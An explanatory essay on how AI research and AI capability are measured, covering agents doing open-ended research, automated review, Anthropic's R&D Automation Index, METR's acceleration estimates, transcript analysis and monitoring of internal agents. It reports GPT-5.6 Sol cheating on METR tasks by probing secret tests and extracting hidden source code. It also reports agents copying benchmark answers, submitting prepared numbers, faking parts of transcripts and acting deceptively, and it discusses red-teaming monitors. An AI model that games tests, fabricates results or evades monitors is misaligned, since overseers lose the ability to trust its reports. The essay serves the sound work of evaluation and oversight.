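An agent reproducing a paper has a number to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no target number. The questions came from two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up or recall the findings. One was about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table differ from what a model normally handles.

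Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and more for computing. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in to fix a software bug, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing.

Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on tables had tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular. This agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled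 on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

The agents could also consult AI reviewers. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the authors raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

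The experiment doesn't show that the AI reviewer was good at its job. Both papers were bad, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The experiment gives some information about the reviewer's true negative rate, q, but none about its true positive rate, p.

The researchers repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to test whether the model or the harness had caused the first failures. This agent found a dataset with real changes, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial ones. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small, and again contributed nothing new. This makes a faulty harness a less likely explanation.

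Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail on two in a row a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They have released their reviews and many of their logs for others to judge, and they plan to test newer models.

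### Automated checks of rigour

Experts who have spent months on a question can't review every paper. Ordinary peer review is quicker but very inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Model reviewers are cheaper, but their verdicts can depend heavily on which model gives them. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a system whose papers matched human work in 14% or 82% of cases, depending on the judge. In another test, AI reviewers gave machine-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8.

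More specific checks may be more dependable. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra graded 135 papers written by nine AI agents. In the first stage, Astra checked, among other things, whether the reported numbers matched the recorded outputs and whether the code did what the paper described. Only 21 papers passed this stage, and none of them also passed the later stages for completeness and scientific quality. Astra graded every paper four times, but repeated grading doesn't help with flaws it consistently misses.

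Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts much of the case for such checks, which human reviewers don't have time for. For example, many researchers preregister a study, publishing their analysis plan before they collect the data so that readers can tell whether the plan changed later. Of 201 preregistered articles, only 14% had a review that mentioned looking at the plan, whereas a model could look at every plan.

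Hullman distinguishes integrity filtering, which checks that a paper is what it claims to be, from epistemic filtering, which uses detectable signs of rigour to decide how good the science is. She objects to the second. Fake citations and code that won't run are reasons to stop a paper, but passing such checks doesn't make the science good, and neither does preregistration or a result that holds up under many different analyses.

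Once acceptance depends on a check, authors will also work to pass it. Suppose a result holds in 8 of 20 reasonable analyses, or 40%. If the author adds 30 minor variations of those eight, the result holds in 38 of 50, or 76%, but the evidence is no better. The author has also spent time on the check that could have gone to work no program measures, such as developing a better theory.

Baumann and colleagues want a moratorium on AI-written reviews until tests show that authors can't game them. They found that AI reviews varied less than human ones and that authors could improve the reviews they received by having a model rewrite the paper. Hullman disagrees with them and thinks no reviewer that relies on proxies will ever pass such a test. She wants developers to state what each check detects, what it is supposed to indicate, which decision it should affect, and how it could mislead.

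Her position seems right for epistemic filters, but integrity checks work much better than those filters when authors aim to pass them. If authors respond by releasing code that runs, the check has achieved its purpose. These checks still need some protection against cheating, since a program could simply print the number in the paper instead of calculating it. This is why Salunkhe and colleagues' grader traced each number to its source.

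### When a second model adds little

A replication is convincing when whatever could have misled the first researchers is unlikely to mislead the second. If a false claim has a 10% chance of surviving one replication attempt, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving five independent attempts. But if in 4% of cases every agent misreads the method in the same way and confirms the claim, and the rest of the 10% comes from independent errors, the claim survives five attempts about 4% of the time. Even fifty attempts would hardly lower that rate.

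Copies of one model are clearly not independent of each other, and models from different developers may not be either, because the errors of capable models are closely correlated. Hullman cites studies in which AI analysts given the same data and question reached results that varied less than those of human analysts. The AI analysts may have made fewer careless mistakes, or they may all have made the same questionable choice, and the narrow range of results can't show which.

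Whether replications share data can matter as much as whether they share a model. If some of the test questions were also in the training data, a new method may beat the old one every time anyone repeats the comparison. Hullman notes that false effects like this can replicate at high rates. Different models using the same data would all confirm the result, while one model with fresh data might refute it.

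A replication can also depend on the original through what the model remembers from training. Salunkhe and colleagues warn that a model may have seen a paper's released code. An agent that writes the method "from scratch" could then reproduce any bug in that code along with the result. Kirgis and colleagues chose unpublished work partly because it avoids this problem.

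## Developers and evaluators who measure models with models

Anyone with the skill can audit a public benchmark or rerun published code. But some of the most important measurements of AI in 2026 come from private records, such as a company's messages or its agents' logs. These records are often so long that models have to do most of the reading. Companies may rely on the results when deciding whether a model is safe to release, but very few people could repeat the work.

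### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's research is done by AI. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. At level AL0, AI plays no part in the work. At AL3, it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement.

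Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal documents, and used its own models to rate the work.

Claude was therefore judging how much Claude had done, so self-preference could have raised the figure. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Mint does not report how often Claude agreed with human raters, which a reader would need to know to correct the 26% for the judge's errors.

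The February figure is some reassurance. If the rater had wrongly graded 10% of lower-level work as AL4, the figure would have been about 10% even if Claude had led nothing, so such mistakes must have been rare then. But the rater may have drifted by August, or staff may have begun to describe similar work differently once they were used to working with agents. Regrading the February records with the August rater would test for drift in the rater, but not for a change in how staff describe their work.

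Even accurate ratings can be hard to interpret. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that the share of work done by AI doesn't reflect how AI changes what a company works on. Suppose staff completed 100 tasks in February and the same 100 in August, but by August Claude also leads 35 experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. Claude's share is 35 out of 135, or 26%, although it has taken over none of the human work.

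Other developers could apply the same scale to their own records, but nobody outside Anthropic can check its 26% figure without access to those messages and documents.

### From a share of the work to a change in speed

Anthropic's safety documents from the same months were cautious about how much AI had sped up research. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that describes the model's safety tests, put it below the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In August the company's Risk Report described research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The Claude Opus 5.5 card in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.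 (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the speed of research. Suppose a project used to take 100 days and Claude now does 26 days' worth of it instantly. The other 74 days remain, so the project is only 1.35 times as fast. Any further speedup depends on how much collaboration helps with the remaining work. If collaboration makes 64 days' worth of it 1.25 times as fast and the last 10 days don't change, the whole project is about 1.6 times as fast. If collaboration makes those 64 days' worth 1.5 times as fast, the project is about 1.9 times as fast, even though the index value could be the same in both cases.

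Amdahl's law says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began writing more code than people could easily review. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, one reader pointed out that if coding takes half the time and the other half can't be sped up, even instant coding can at most double output.

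Staff surveys don't settle how fast research is moving either, because nobody knows how to convert personal productivity into overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through productivity gains would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a gain of about 40-fold, and argues that 5-fold would probably be enough if "productivity" means that researchers effectively work that much faster. It also says that another group's forecasting model implies about 8-fold. Given this range, a reported 10-fold productivity gain could mean that research had more than doubled in speed or barely changed.

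### An outside estimate

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers spent August 12 to October 29 examining Anthropic's data on training and computing power, looking at results from unreleased models, and interviewing staff.

Their main evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

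This measures how fast the models improve, whatever the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, though with great uncertainty. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is less than a doubling, but the uncertainty is large enough that AI may have doubled the pace.

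The estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders couldn't have tested. METR also saw the results of informal Slack polls, in which staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. It considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a more productive employee doesn't necessarily make the whole company faster.

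The disagreement matters for safety decisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration overall. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, went further and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had probably been crossed.

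Readers can't judge this dispute for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

### One model, three time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated (METR, 2026).

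| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR tested GPT-5.6 on a suite of over 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness.

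METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task didn't allow. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In its post, METR doesn't say whether people or models flagged these runs, or how often they were wrong. Such mistakes affect the standard result, since a missed cheat counts as a success and a legitimate solution flagged as cheating counts as a failure.

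Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five cheats. Its success rate is 20% if the cheats count as failures, 40% if the evaluator discards them and 70% if they count as successes. The first two rates suggest a time horizon below 16 hours, and the third suggests one above it.

Counting cheats as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. That helps explain why the upper limit for the middle estimate is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

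METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest was far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so another evaluator might find a different rate even with the same tasks. Most evaluators couldn't repeat the test exactly, because OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a special version of the model.

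After the independent test failed, METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had measured and supplied.

### When models read the transcripts

An agent's transcript can often show whether it cheated, which its score can't. The transcript records the task, the agent's reasoning, the tools it used and what they returned. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has increasingly analysed transcripts alongside scores to check its claims about what models can do and to understand how they fail.

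*A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes how researchers used an automated tool called Docent to examine 2,184 of the 25,000 agent runs on a public leaderboard. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the benchmark's own page through a web search and took the answer from it. In another, DeepSeek V3 was supposed to reproduce a paper's results, but when it couldn't process a document, it submitted a number prepared in advance. A person can confirm each case by reading a short passage from the log.

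The task is harder when evaluators need to find out how and why a large group of agents worked together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the records of about 1,200 OpenAI agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1.2 million entries from the system that carried the messages and around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read one transcript of two million tokens.

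Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the reading. They often directed other agents, looked for patterns, and selected passages for the three researchers to inspect. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI.

The researchers checked some of the work against independent evidence. To find out whether the transcripts were complete enough, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the messages, though many transcripts had small gaps. They also reconstructed when each action happened and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

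The researchers had no such answer key for the analysis agents' explanations of what the other agents were doing. They spot-checked the explanations by hand, but a short passage often made little sense without much more of the transcript. They found several serious errors only after some time. One analysis agent had missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

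Some errors were harder to notice because they affected the tone of a summary more than its facts. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, but it had the same bias and made the error worse by suggesting that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

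GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The transcripts weren't completely reliable either, since agents had faked parts of roughly 7% of them. The fabrications METR found were small and obvious.

METR thinks a person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that people couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without AI. METR's estimate of how complete the records were deserves more trust than its account of the agents' motives, because the estimate is supported by a random sample, while model-written summaries shaped much of the account.

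### Automated audits of everyday behaviour

Developers also use models to audit what their agents do in ordinary work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, Mint reports. An online monitor checks each action before it happens. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards for problems that develop more slowly. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

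These figures measure how often the monitors flag actions, not how accurate the monitors are. Reviewing the 50 cases can reveal false alarms among the most serious warnings, but not misconduct that neither system flagged. The usual way to check for missed misconduct is to read a random sample of unflagged actions, but this is impractical when misconduct is rare. If one in every 100,000 unflagged actions were harmful, people would have to read about 300,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

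A more practical test is to plant harmful actions, as evaluators plant errors in outputs, and see whether the monitor catches them. In March 2026 METR's *Featured Research* listed a project to red-team Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, or look for ways past them. As with planted errors, the results cover only the kinds of misconduct the testers thought of.

### Access and independence

Developers have good reasons to measure their own models. They can test a model before release, search records they could never publish, and repeat a measurement every month with little extra work. METR's outside assessment took 11 weeks. It also needed Anthropic's data on unreleased models, so an evaluator with access only to public models would have estimated a smaller acceleration.

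But the developer has an interest in the answer. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment. Evidence of faster progress might attract investors, but it could also show that the company had reached one of its own safety thresholds. The bias could therefore go either way, so an outsider can't correct for it by assuming that every figure is too high. A company can also choose which measurements to publish and when.

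Outside reviewers have disagreed with the companies that invite them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One reason was a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to accurately estimate the kind of effects the survey asked about.

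These reviewers still depend on the companies in other ways. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts model access and free tokens from developers. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on the GPT-5.6 Sol test before it was published. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But it warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

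Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that it had made redactions, but kept the right to redact private evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but not against letting a second group of evaluators see the evidence.

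In the August investigation, the researchers also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. METR discloses that this concern affected some of its decisions during drafting and negotiations over redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

One proposed solution is to embed evaluators inside the company. In September Anthropic announced plans to bring in people from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the R&D Automation Index. In November McCandlish said this commitment was separate from METR's assessment, which had begun much earlier.

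Embedded evaluators could fill the most obvious gap in the index by rating a random sample of work without seeing Claude's ratings. If they rated 200 pieces of work and the true share were 26%, the human estimate would have a standard error of about three percentage points, which is precise enough to confirm a rise from 1% to 26%. The sample would also show where the human raters disagreed with Claude.

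According to The Decoder, METR wants people investigating why a model misbehaved to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

In the cases described here, developers still grant all of this access voluntarily. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also wants developers to rely on independent evaluators, but that President Trump has rejected new rules. Some critics of the August investigation want a law requiring developers to admit outside investigators after a serious incident, with the kind of access and editorial independence that air-crash investigators have. Under such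 a law, a company could not withhold evidence because it expected an unfavourable report.
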